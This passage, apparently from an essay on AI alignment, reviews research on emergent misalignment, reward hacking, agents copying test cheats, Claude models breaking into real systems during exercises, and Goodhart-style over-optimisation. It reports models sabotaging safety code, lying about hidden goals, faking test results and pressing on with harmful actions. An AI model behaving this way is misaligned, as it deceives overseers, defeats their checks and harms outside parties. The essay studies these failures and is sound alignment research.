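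Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code but had the users ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. These models showed no broad misalignment on the standard questions, so what the models learned must have depended on the apparent reason for writing the code. Shard theory can accommodate this, because the computations that lead to a teaching example differ from those that lead to a hidden flaw. But nothing in the insecure code concerned Nazis or medicine. The breadth of the change in the models trained without a legitimate purpose is easier to understand if training moved them towards the sort of character who would slip flaws into other people's programs.

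Later work supports this reading. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the effect with several other datasets, with reinforcement learning on reasoning models, and in models that had received no safety training. They compared the models' internal activity before and after training and found that a "toxic persona" feature controlled the effect most strongly. Vetter and colleagues found that strengthening single features in four open models could make well-behaved models misaligned up to 62% of the time, and that adjusting such features brought misaligned models almost back to normal. Fine-tuning had also weakened features linked to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant.

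So this is mainly a case of different values taking over, though the old ones also weakened. The effect occurs in more than one company's models and with training data other than code. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews earlier work that found it in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports.

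The spread is uneven, however. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal response to a question before the narrow training helped predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. This gives some support to Pope's hope that developers can learn how a model's training affects what it does later.

Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour with a few hundred harmless examples, but Dubiński and colleagues showed that a repaired or diluted model can pass the usual tests and still misbehave when the prompt resembles the bad data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when they asked for the answer as a Python string, a model trained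 on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. A developer who didn't know about the insecure code would have little reason to try that format.

Training on good examples afterwards worked much better than mixing them in. After 10,000 such examples, 0.41% of responses in the coding format were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that format. In both cases the model showed the helpful persona in most conversations and the bad one in a context that the good examples had never covered.

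### Cheating, and what the cheating means

Insecure code written to order is an artificial source of bad values. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which studied a behavior that occurs in ordinary training. A model reward hacks when it gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The researchers told a model about such flaws, either in its prompts or through invented documents that it read in training. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, where it could exploit those flaws.

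After the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse on tests unrelated to the cheating. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, it tried to sabotage the safety study's code by writing a weaker tool for detecting misalignment. In another test, it wrote in its private reasoning that its goal was to hack Anthropic's servers, then answered with a plausible lie about wanting to help people.

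The model became more misaligned when the training prompts strictly forbade cheating. When the prompts allowed it, the model still cheated, but Dubiński and colleagues report that misalignment fell by 75 to 90%. Researchers call allowing the cheating in training prompts inoculation prompting, and Anthropic has begun to use it in training Claude.

Turner's account of reward offers a natural explanation. If reward strengthens the thoughts present when it arrives, rewarding a model for cheating with permission strengthens something like "use the allowed trick", while rewarding it for cheating against orders strengthens "break the rule and hide it". MacDiarmid and colleagues themselves suggest an explanation closer to the persona view, in which models learn from human text to associate cheating with bad character, and permission interrupts that association. On either account, the same actions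 and rewards can produce different values, so a developer who wants a human-aligned shard has to consider how the model interprets an action as well as whether the action deserves a reward.

Anthropic also tried to repair the misaligned model with ordinary training on human feedback in conversations. The model then behaved well in tests that resembled chat, but up to 70% of the misalignment remained in tests where it had to carry out tasks on its own. The good values it learned in conversation did not become active, or at least did not prevail, when it worked alone. The shift in this experiment was only from chatting to programming, and the hospital planner would face the same kind of shift.

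It remains uncertain how general the result is. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK government's AI Security Institute, repeated the study with four open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. All four learned to cheat when their prompts described the tricks but asked the models not to use them. When information about the tricks came only from documents, the two Olmo models learned to cheat and the two GPT-OSS models did not.

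Broad misalignment followed much less reliably. Among the Olmo models trained on the documents, the overall rate ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%, and most of the increase came from a single test, "Frame Colleague", on which one model reached 65%. In the discussion that followed, a reader pointed out that encouragement to cheat had produced the highest average misalignment, which seems to contradict Anthropic's findings. Golechha and colleagues agreed that the low rates and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much.

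Permitting bad behavior during training can also leave models prone to it when a cue appears. In one of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, the training data included 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. Models trained on the data called themselves Hitler 31% of the time when a question used that format. The researchers then trained new models on the same data with an added instruction to "adopt an unexpected character" when role-playing. Most of these models rarely or never called themselves Hitler without the instruction, but did so almost every time with it. Even telling them never to adopt unexpected characters often led them to call themselves Hitler.

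Anthropic's training differs from this in two ways that probably help. Its model learned from its own attempts, and the training included its written reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tested each feature separately on models that had learned to give obviously false answers to trivia questions. Learning from its own answers rather than another model's cut GPT-4.1's rate of misaligned answers under the original instruction from 21.6% to 11.6%. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 3.1% when the training data included reasoning and 18.4% when it didn't.

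A model can also act badly without a malicious persona. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that o3 sabotaged tests and falsified records in some of their scenarios, but its reasoning never sounded like a villain's. It also gave no misaligned answers when asked some of the questions that Betley's and MacDiarmid's teams used. Successful cheating was rare in that stage of o3's training, so this isn't a direct test of Anthropic's result.

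### Good conduct spreads too

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stories about well-behaved AI could make a model better, just as stories about villains may make it worse. The researchers trained language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models differed only in the material about AI in their training text. For two of them, the researchers added invented documents, about 1% of the total, about an AI in a high-stakes situation. The AI chose the harmful action in one model's documents and the responsible action in the other's.

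They then gave each model thousands of short scenarios about topics like deception and avoiding shutdown, and asked it to choose between two actions, one of them misaligned. Some scenarios came from sources that the added documents had not covered. The table shows the share of misaligned choices before any training as an assistant.

| What the model read about AI | Scenarios the documents covered | Scenarios they did not cover |
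|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Only the good examples carried over to new scenarios. Adding them also worked better than removing discussion of AI, perhaps because the added documents often described an AI that considered the harmful option and explained why it declined. The benefit persisted after later training as an assistant. When told to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text.

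Good conduct evidently can spread to new scenarios, but the test was easy because the scenarios came from writing about AI safety and the models only had to pick an answer. A model could do well by learning that the AI in these scenarios makes the responsible choice, without this affecting what it does during a long task. The good examples also did not protect models against emergent misalignment when later training included harmful data.

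Developers can also train a character directly. *Open Character Training* (2025) tests a method for doing this on three open models with 11 personas, using written principles and dialogues in which the model reflects on itself. The trained characters were more robust than those produced by prompting or by adjusting the model's internal activity. A character that persists despite attempts to change it is some evidence of stable values, although the method could work even if most of the 11 personas were not kind.

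### Good conduct that failed under new conditions

In these experiments, researchers set out to change a model's values. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, instead examines unplanned failures. On four occasions during security exercises, Anthropic's Claude models broke into real companies' systems. The models were told that the exercise was a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

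Anthropic first attributed the incidents largely to a wrong belief, since the models kept referring to the internet as simulated. It later changed its mind. Researchers reran parts of the transcripts with altered evidence to see what would change the models' behaviour, and the three models they studied closely turned out to differ:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. Clues that nobody had authorised it made the model much less likely to proceed. This was mostly a wrong belief, together with too little concern to check it.
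- An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It stopped as soon as it discovered the mistake, so a wrong belief seems to have been the main cause. In most reruns, however, it carried on, which suggests that its concern for outsiders was fragile.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed. Stronger signs that the internet was real made it more likely to admit possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Here the drive to finish the task seems to have overridden concern for other people.

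Mythos 5's belief may have come from that drive. When the researchers showed other copies of the model the same evidence without the rest of the task, those copies were much more likely to take it as a sign of a real system. Shard theory offers a possible explanation: shards influence decisions in whatever ways have worked before, and the thought "this is only a simulation" would help a task-completing shard prevail. But if reward had taught the model this habit, it would probably have become more common during reinforcement learning. Anthropic found examples of such biased reasoning in training but no increase in its rate, and could not identify a single cause.

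Anthropic stresses that the models never pursued anything beyond the assigned exercise or tried to hide what they had done. In a simulated version of the most serious incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, this time correctly, that the situation was simulated, so the 30% may overstate how often they would do so in a real situation.

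In each of the Claude incidents, a model was working alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied what happens when models can see one another's work. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents running on six commercial models. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code to fool the test, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible.

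Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' programs. Once the record showed a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% for the newer GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that other researchers found an earlier Claude model far more likely to copy cheats than an OpenAI model, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

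Vaid considers two explanations. The record may act as permission, or it may supply a method that works. Permission clearly matters, since copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Even without a cheat to copy, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 who did not read this. The method matters too. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway.

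When the record left the cheat unlabelled, a message from an honest teammate naming the rule and the faulty test cut cheating from 54 in 84 to 18 in 84. The agents already had the rule in their instructions, so for many of them, respect for it was probably inactive until the reminder. When the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning. In those cases, a tendency to do what the system accepts seems to have taken over, much as the experimenter's authority did with Milgram's volunteers.

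The change was mostly temporary. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated on a second problem 70% of the time if they were still in the same conversation. Agents whose first problem had come with an empty record cheated 32% of the time. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time. The models' weights never changed, so these agents had not acquired new values in the way Betley's models had.

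In networks of 256 agents with no acceptance labels, cheating still spread between neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem, so even widespread cheating on one problem did not always carry over to another.

Some AI agents in a group can behave well while others cheat. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical problems. One agent found a way to trick the proof checker, and others copied the method from the shared library. Some agents instead checked the suspicious proofs, warned other agents, filed complaints and suggested repairs. All the agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and had the same instruction not to cheat, so the difference must have come largely from chance and what each agent had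 encountered.

### The distance to a superintelligent domain

All these settings are far from a superintelligent domain. Although the inputs are often new to the model, the moral questions are familiar. The researchers could score each answer because people already know that it is wrong to break into a stranger's computer or fake a test result. Nobody has a comparable standard for judging what an AI should do with the treatment that ends grief.

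The models' concepts hardly had to change either. "Cheating" meant the same thing in Vaid's teams as it had in training, and Claude Opus 4.7 had the concept of a real company. A skilled person would also have had most of the same options, although the Claude models pursued them for 10 to 34 hours at a stretch. Of these settings, the closest to a self-generated shift is a team of agents whose cheats change what the others see. Even there, a person could read the record and understand what had gone wrong.

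Failures in such easy conditions are therefore more informative than successes. If a model's concern for outsiders fails in a programming exercise, it is unlikely to hold up better when the stakes are higher and the harm is harder to recognise, unless later training strengthens it. Claude Opus 5.5's perfect record with the faulty test is encouraging, but its instructions stated the rule and what to do if the task was impossible.

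## Whether a learned concept of human good still fits when new options appear

If the care shard in the hospital planner is fully active and outweighs its rivals, the system will choose whatever its world model represents as good for people. Whether people would want the result depends on its concept of good, which developers could test only on options that existed at the time.

Some abilities of a superintelligence would make ordinary concepts hard to apply. If a system can copy minds, it is no longer clear what counts as a person. Someone might agree to a dangerous job, and the system might then make a thousand copies of her and send them to do it. Each copy would remember agreeing, but only one person weighed the risk. If the system can redesign desires, it could raise welfare by making people content with what they have, perhaps more easily than by improving their lives. And if it can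 talk almost anyone into almost anything, a person's agreement is no longer good evidence of what they want. The system can't have learned what to do in these cases from ordinary conversations, because the people in them had one mind each, fairly stable desires and a real ability to refuse.

### When the world model changes

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) is an early formal treatment of the problem. An agent's ontology is the set of things and states in its model of the world. De Blanc calls a change in ontology a crisis when the agent's goal no longer has a clear meaning in the new one. In his example, an agent that knows only classical physics has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum mechanics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, and its goal would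 then refer to nothing.

De Blanc's remedy is to translate each state of the new model into states of the old one and apply the old goal to the translation. To find this translation, his program searched for a pair, one in each direction, that let each model predict the other's behaviour as accurately as possible. He tried it on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor with four positions, and which then learns that there are five. The best of ten runs matched the new right-hand end to the old one and split the new middle position about equally between the two old middle positions. The agent would therefore still walk to the end, which seems right.

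Consent is harder to translate than a corridor. In an assistant's early world model, people either agree or refuse, and those who agree have usually understood the proposal and could have said no. Later the system learns to model each person in detail, as a process that turns messages into answers. Suppose 30% of patients would join a medical trial after reading a neutral description, but the system can write each of them a personal message, free of lies and threats, that gets a yes 99% of the time. It now needs to know which states of its new model count as consent, and there are several candidates:

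- The patient says yes. The system can then get consent to nearly anything, and a shard that bids against acting without consent will almost never object.
- The patient says yes, and the wording made no difference. Hardly anyone would then consent to anything, since a neutral description is also a choice of wording.
- The patient would say yes to most fair descriptions. This is closer to what people mean, but someone still has to decide which descriptions are fair.
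- The patient would approve after learning how the system chose the message. But the system also has to write that explanation, and it can make the explanation just as persuasive.

De Blanc's method could easily favour the simplest reading of consent, which would include people who have met a nearly irresistible message. In the old model, people who consent say yes, turn up and don't complain. People who have met such a message do the same, so a translation that aims only to preserve predictions probably wouldn't separate the two groups. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and too slow for large models, and hoped to start work on the question rather than settle it.

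A shard has no written definition to translate. Its concept can change gradually as the world model learns. This may avoid a sudden crisis, but the concept could settle on any of these readings without anyone noticing. Turner lists ontological shift as an open problem in his speculative story about training an AI to value diamonds.

### What hard selection does to an imperfect concept

One might hope that a slightly wrong concept would lead to slightly worse results. The argument from extreme optimisation concludes that it could cost nearly everything:

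1. The system's concept of human good is accurate in ordinary cases but sometimes wrong in unusual ones.
2. A more capable system can think of more plans, including stranger ones.
3. It carries out the plan that its concept rates highest.
4. A plan can earn a very high rating by being very good or by being badly overrated, so the top-rated plan is usually overrated.
5. Among strange plans, the largest errors are much larger than the largest real differences in value.
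6. As the system becomes more capable, the rating of its chosen plan therefore comes to consist mostly of error, and the plan may be worth no more than one picked at random.

The mathematics concerns the last three steps. Let a plan's rating be *U* = *V* + *E*, where *V* is its true value and *E* is an independent error. According to *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an essay named after Goodhart's law (a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target), the expected *V* at a rating of *u* in the simplest cases is

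*u* × Cov(*U*, *V*) / Var(*U*)

If *V* and *E* both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the covariance of *U* and *V* is 1 and the variance of *U* is 2. The expected true value is therefore *u*/2. On average, half the rating is error, but the expected true value still rises with the rating, without limit. A system like this would do less good than it expected, but still a great deal.

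The result changes if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values become rare more slowly than in any exponential distribution. The table compares normal errors with errors from Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed. True value follows the standard normal distribution in both cases, so a random plan is worth 0 on average.

| Rating *u* | Expected true value with normal errors | Expected true value with heavy-tailed errors |
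|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.20 |

When errors are heavy-tailed, selecting for high ratings helps at first, but selecting harder undoes the benefit. A true value near 20 is almost impossible here, while an error of that size is only rare. A rating of 20 is therefore strong evidence of a large error and gives almost no information about whether the plan is good.

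Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this happens under the following conditions:

- *V* and *E* are independent, and *V* has a finite average.
- *E* is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. If *E*<sub>1</sub> and *E*<sub>2</sub> are independent draws of the error, Pr(*E*<sub>1</sub> + *E*<sub>2</sub> > *x*) / Pr(*E* > *x*) approaches 2 as *x* grows. In other words, when two errors have a huge sum, one of them is usually huge by itself.
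- *V* has a sufficiently lighter tail than *E*. For some *p* > 1, *t*<sup>*p*</sup> × Pr(*V* > *t*) / Pr(*E* > *t*) approaches 0 as *t* grows.

The expected *V* among plans rated at least *t* then falls back to the average *V* of all plans as *t* grows. More hopefully, they also prove that the expected *V* grows without limit if *V* has a finite average and no upper limit, and the error's tail is so light that Pr(*E* > *t* + 1) / Pr(*E* > *t*) approaches 0.

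"Catastrophic" here means only that selection achieves nothing. One reader of the original essay objected that this isn't so bad, since it leaves people where they started. The reply was that a random plan from a weak system may be harmless, but a superintelligence acting at random might irreversibly put the whole world into a random state.

Developers often try to limit the damage by penalising a model for moving away from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail when ratings are heavy-tailed. A model can behave normally almost all the time and, with a probability of about *c*/*t*, produce something rated above *t*. As *t* grows, the divergence shrinks towards zero, but the average rating still rises by at least about *c*. The discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* mentions a proof by Cassidy Laidlaw that a penalty based on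 chi-squared divergence instead does limit the gap between rating and true value. But this penalty also stops the new model from becoming vastly more likely than the old one to reach any particular state, which is a serious restriction if the aim is to do things no earlier system could do.

There is little evidence so far that real ratings have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two small open reward models, networks that predict how people would rate a text. The scores looked light-tailed on 16,000 texts from a chat model. They also searched for inputs that would make one of the reward models wrongly produce extreme scores and found nothing dramatic, though they concede that a stronger search might.

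Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Other researchers had found that optimising against small reward models eventually makes the results worse, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues think this is most likely because the errors depend on true value. They also give an example in which making some errors smaller does harm. True value follows the standard normal distribution. Errors have a variance of 4 for plans worth between −1 and 1, and are zero for all other plans. A plan with a very high rating is then almost certainly a mediocre one with a large error, because excellent plans get no boost. Kwa and colleagues say that the expected true value falls to 0 in the limit. By my arithmetic it approaches 1, but in both cases stronger selection eventually stops helping.

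Selecting highly rated plans can also do harm when rating errors depend on the plans' true value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies values and errors that are normally distributed and correlated. If value has variance *a*, error has variance *b* and their covariance is *c*, the expected value at a high rating is about (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*) times the rating. This multiplier is positive whenever value varies more than error, which is the case the paper analyses. It can be negative if errors vary more and the worst plans tend to be the most overrated. With *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, it is −1/4, so a plan's expected value falls as its rating rises. In the paper's heavy-tailed example, where low-value plans tend to have large errors, selection drives the true value to its minimum. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*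 (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it does harm.

A learned concept of consent could easily fail in a harmful way. A critic of the independence assumption pointed out that an expert's opinion of a proposal is normally good evidence of its quality, but not if the proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation. The plans that need the most persuasion to win approval are often those people would otherwise have refused, so the error in judging these plans is large because their value is low.

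### Steering by prototypes

Turner rejects the assumption that the system carries out whichever plan its concept of human good rates highest. In his example, a mother wants her son to take school seriously. If she makes him care about being judged hard-working, he gains from any scheme that fools the judge, so she would need a judge that no scheme could fool. He has no use for such a scheme if he cares about working hard instead. He may still misjudge how much he will learn from a book, but he isn't looking for books that will mislead him.

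In Turner's account, shards help to produce plans as well as rate them. They influence what the system thinks about next, and because they formed around typical cases, they steer it towards futures that contain such cases. Someone who likes sweets doesn't need a definition that settles every borderline sweet, and would still like sweets after losing a few of the habits behind that preference. Similarly, a welfare shard would favour futures in which people are healthy, have friends and run their own lives. The system would have no reason to search for the strangest arrangement that still qualifies as welfare, so it wouldn't need an evaluator that is right about every imaginable plan.

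This is a good answer to the worry that a system will exploit flaws in its own standards. A person who wants to spend time with friends doesn't seek a daydream so vivid that it feels like friendship, because they know no friends would be there. But Byrnes objected that Turner had only hidden the conflict. Suppose a programmer and an AI both want diamonds, but their concepts of a diamond differ. The AI may find a method that it considers a brilliant new way of making diamonds and the programmer considers a loophole. The AI has no internal conflict that would alert it to the problem.

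Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, made a similar objection. Training might reward the thought "this will make pretty, transparent rocks", which led to diamonds at the time, and the mature system might then fill the universe with clear quartz. Turner replied that values don't have to be perfect. Someone who loves pink diamonds and someone who loves white ones would both make diamonds. Shah and Turner are each right about their own case, so the outcome depends on whether training leaves a small difference in taste, which is harmless, or a concept built on the wrong feature, which is not.

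Turner's reply also depends on how the system plans. He points out that people usually compare only a handful of plans, so errors are unlikely to decide the outcome. The table's heavy-tailed errors support this: the best-rated of three random plans has an expected true value of about 0.5, close to the 0.6 it would have with normal errors. But the best-rated of a million plans has an expected true value below 0.05 with heavy-tailed errors, compared with about 3.4 with normal ones. An imperfect concept that is safe when a system compares a few plans can therefore become useless when it compares a great many.

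A superintelligent system could hardly rely on only a modest search for plans. Shah argued that plans that achieve something extraordinary are rare, so some process has to select strongly for them, even if the system consciously compares only two or three at the end. Turner's rough sketch of a planner starts with a plan to do nothing, generates five changes at a time and keeps any change that the shard rates as an improvement, until it finds no more. Each step is small, but thousands of them, with a good source of ideas, could produce a plan far from any typical case.

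Turner answers that a reflective system will predict that some kinds of search tend to turn up plans that fool it, so its shards will bid against running those searches. One of his defenders imagined a diamond-making AI that refused to accept slightly less pure diamonds until it had found a way to stop itself from lowering the standard repeatedly. A system that cautious about welfare would be much safer than one that took the top-rated plan.

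Such caution protects the system only from what it would itself regard as mistakes. If its concept of consent is "the patient said yes", no amount of reflection will reveal anything wrong with the irresistible message. New options also tend to be typical in some respects and not in others. People with a brain implant that makes them cheerful might have friends, jobs and good health, like the people in the training data, and differ only in why they are cheerful. Whether the shard bids against the implant depends on whether the prototype included the causes of happiness, which ordinary cases would rarely have tested.

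### Humans aligned with ants

A system could avoid such errors by refusing to go beyond familiar cases, but this has a drawback. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, tries to show how large that drawback could be. He notes that nobody can give an example of an option that humans could never have dreamed of. He therefore imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans with ants' interests, as the ants conceive of them, and writes seven short memoirs in the voices of these humans.

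In the first memoir, the humans do only tasks that ants understand. They build bridges and spear anteaters, but when a disease kills the colonies, the humans have no idea what to do. In the second, the humans have more freedom and get their satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony, so they breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside the ants. The ants couldn't have foreseen this, and no one could explain it to them afterwards.

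In the next three memoirs, added restrictions prevent such farms. One group is allowed to study disease but not to change how it acts, so it identifies a deadly fungus but the colonies still collapse. Another may only give the ants information, and it has no way to tell them about infection. A third may act on its theories only in ways ants would recognise, so it leads infected ants away from the nest but can't use an antifungal, and many colonies die.

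In the sixth memoir, the humans may do anything except alter what ants hold sacred, such as the structure of the ant hill. They fill other planets with laboratories that guard against disease and meteorites, while the ants stay on Earth exactly as they are, even if they might have liked to spread. In the seventh, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences works out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. After some controversy, it decides that the ants would like to travel close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster.

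The restricted humans leave most of their ability to help the ants unused. The Council uses more of it, but its decisions depend more on human theories than on what ants think. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because an ant that understood relativity would no longer be much like an ant. He suggests that if there are moral facts, a superintelligence might discover them and people might feel safer letting it judge, though he adds that those facts might favour replacing humanity with a society of lizards.

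The comparison exaggerates the gap in at least two ways. Ants can't ask questions, whereas people can learn a great deal about an unfamiliar option if someone explains it patiently. Conitzer considers this but finds it hard to be confident that nothing important lies beyond human understanding, since people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century. Also, the humans in his comparison had to work out ant concepts from outside, whereas language models learn human concepts from an enormous body of human writing. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that having concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in training makes them more likely to shape an AI's motives. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not tie their motives to it. The antifungal may therefore be a poor example of what people would have to forgo. Much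 of what a superintelligence could offer, such as a cure for a known disease, would achieve a familiar result by new means, and a system with sound human concepts could judge the result.

### The reactions that people consult

De Blanc ended by suggesting that researchers study how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes. Byrnes's proposed answer is that people judge whether a strange arrangement counts as human flourishing by thinking about it, noticing how they react and reasoning from there, as well as by comparing it with stored examples. Applying the phrase therefore draws on their whole capacity for moral judgement, which comes partly from inborn reactions. An AI that learned the concept from examples has no such reactions to consult, so it may extend the concept in a way that fits every past case but that people would find appalling.

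Byrnes describes the resulting dilemma for developers in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. They can keep adjusting the system's desires with rewards as new cases arise, but then it may learn to exploit flaws in the rewards. Or they can limit the adjustments and leave the system to extend its concepts by itself. Byrnes calls this problem "concept extrapolation" and offers no neat solution.

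Byrnes doesn't expect an AI to satisfy its values by redefining them. *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain like model based RL AGI* compares it to someone who loves the moon and learns that a villain plans to blow it up. That person wouldn't choose to believe that "the moon" is a paper circle on the ceiling, because they would judge the idea by what they care about now. Byrnes worries more that training will attach the AI's motivation to the wrong thing from the start, such as people saying the words "human flourishing". Giving an AI something like human social instincts might supply the missing reactions, but *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* warns that the AI could still end up with the wrong "moral circle", the set of beings whose interests count. If minds can be copied, that circle would determine whether a thousand copies matter a thousand times as much as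 one person or not at all.

One reader replied that Byrnes underrates how well current models extend human moral judgement. The reader guessed that if Byrnes spent a day thinking about how good some possible future would be, he would agree more with Claude 4 Opus, a model from 2025, than with most humans who had also thought about it for a day. The reader put only about 70% on shared human reactions bringing people into agreement after much longer reflection. The reader still thought it would be a bad idea to let such a model control the future.

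History also gives some reason to doubt that inborn reactions are a good guide. For centuries most people lived alongside slavery without objecting, though they could see the suffering. Another commenter concluded that morality learned through language and argument may be a better basis for alignment than social instinct, and language models learn from that kind of material.

These replies weaken Byrnes's claim that an AI can't extend moral concepts without human reactions, at least for cases that people can picture and discuss. But the comparison with Claude is a guess about how a model would judge cases, and a model that judges a case well may still act on something other than that judgement, as BERT did when it failed to use information it had about the lawyer and the judge. And no one can score a model's judgement of an option that no human has yet understood.

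An AI can also make up for the reactions it lacks by asking people, or by predicting what they would say. This works least well when an option changes people's reactions. Suppose 40% of mourners want the treatment that ends grief, and 95% of those who take it are glad afterwards, including many who had to be talked into it. If the system goes by what people want beforehand, it leaves most mourners untreated, and if it goes by what they say afterwards, it treats nearly everyone. Many people would trust the earlier answer when the treatment is for grief and the later one when it is for heroin addiction. A system that has learned both judgements still has to decide which case a new desire resembles.

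## Whether values spread as far as abilities do

A system will have to decide whether to end grief only if it can design the treatment. New situations come largely from new abilities, so much depends on whether a system's values extend as far as its abilities do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and his colleague Nate Soares think they won't. Quintin Pope and the AI researcher Beren Millidge think values will extend further than abilities, because judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about.

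### The sharp left turn

Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), predicts that some team will eventually train an AI that masters fields far outside its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, well enough to threaten the world. It probably won't need practice at its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the moon although evolution never selected them for rocket engineering. At the same time, he expects its good behaviour to prove shallow and fail. He calls this transition the sharp left turn. The AI wouldn't have to redesign itself for this to happen, since humans can't redesign their brains, yet with machines they fly higher and carry more cargo than any other animal.

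Yudkowsky gave much of the underlying reasoning in *AGI Ruin* (2022). Put together, their argument runs as follows:

1. The world corrects false beliefs. In every field, a system whose predictions or plans fail gets evidence that it was wrong.
2. The same ways of thinking work in nearly every field, so training on very different tasks pushes systems towards the same general competence.
3. The world doesn't correct values in this way. Many goals lead to the same good behaviour in training, and a system can pursue any of them competently.
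4. When general competence takes a system into new fields, its abilities will work there, but its behaviour will depend on which goal it happened to learn.
5. Almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to avoid shutdown and get round other restrictions.
6. Abilities will therefore extend further than good behaviour.

Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains a system to let its operators remove it from games, to answer moral dilemmas well, and not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely. He expects the last lesson to hold after the sharp left turn and the shutdown training to fail. This fits the argument, since the lesson that holds is about accuracy.

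*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a 2026 essay from the AI company Goodfire, gives a clearer example. Suppose a model learns from flawed data to expect answers to logarithm problems to start with a 2. Later it simulates a suspension bridge in a storm, gets nonsense, and traces the error to this habit. Now suppose a model learns from flawed ratings to value both niceness and making people depend on it. If it notices the second desire, no failed prediction will show that the desire was a mistake, and whether the model keeps it will depend on what the model already values.

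The essay also explains why sloppy training can still produce capable systems. An engineer who accidentally supplies Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather records still gets a more knowledgeable model, but a similar mistake in rewarding niceness produces a different value. More speculatively, the essay suggests that good values may reduce the reward a model earns in training. A model with human-like empathy might put effort into considering whether its ten millionth calculus problem is worth doing, and training would then favour a model with narrower interests. But the lost reward could be small if the model learned when such questions matter.

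### Humans and genetic fitness

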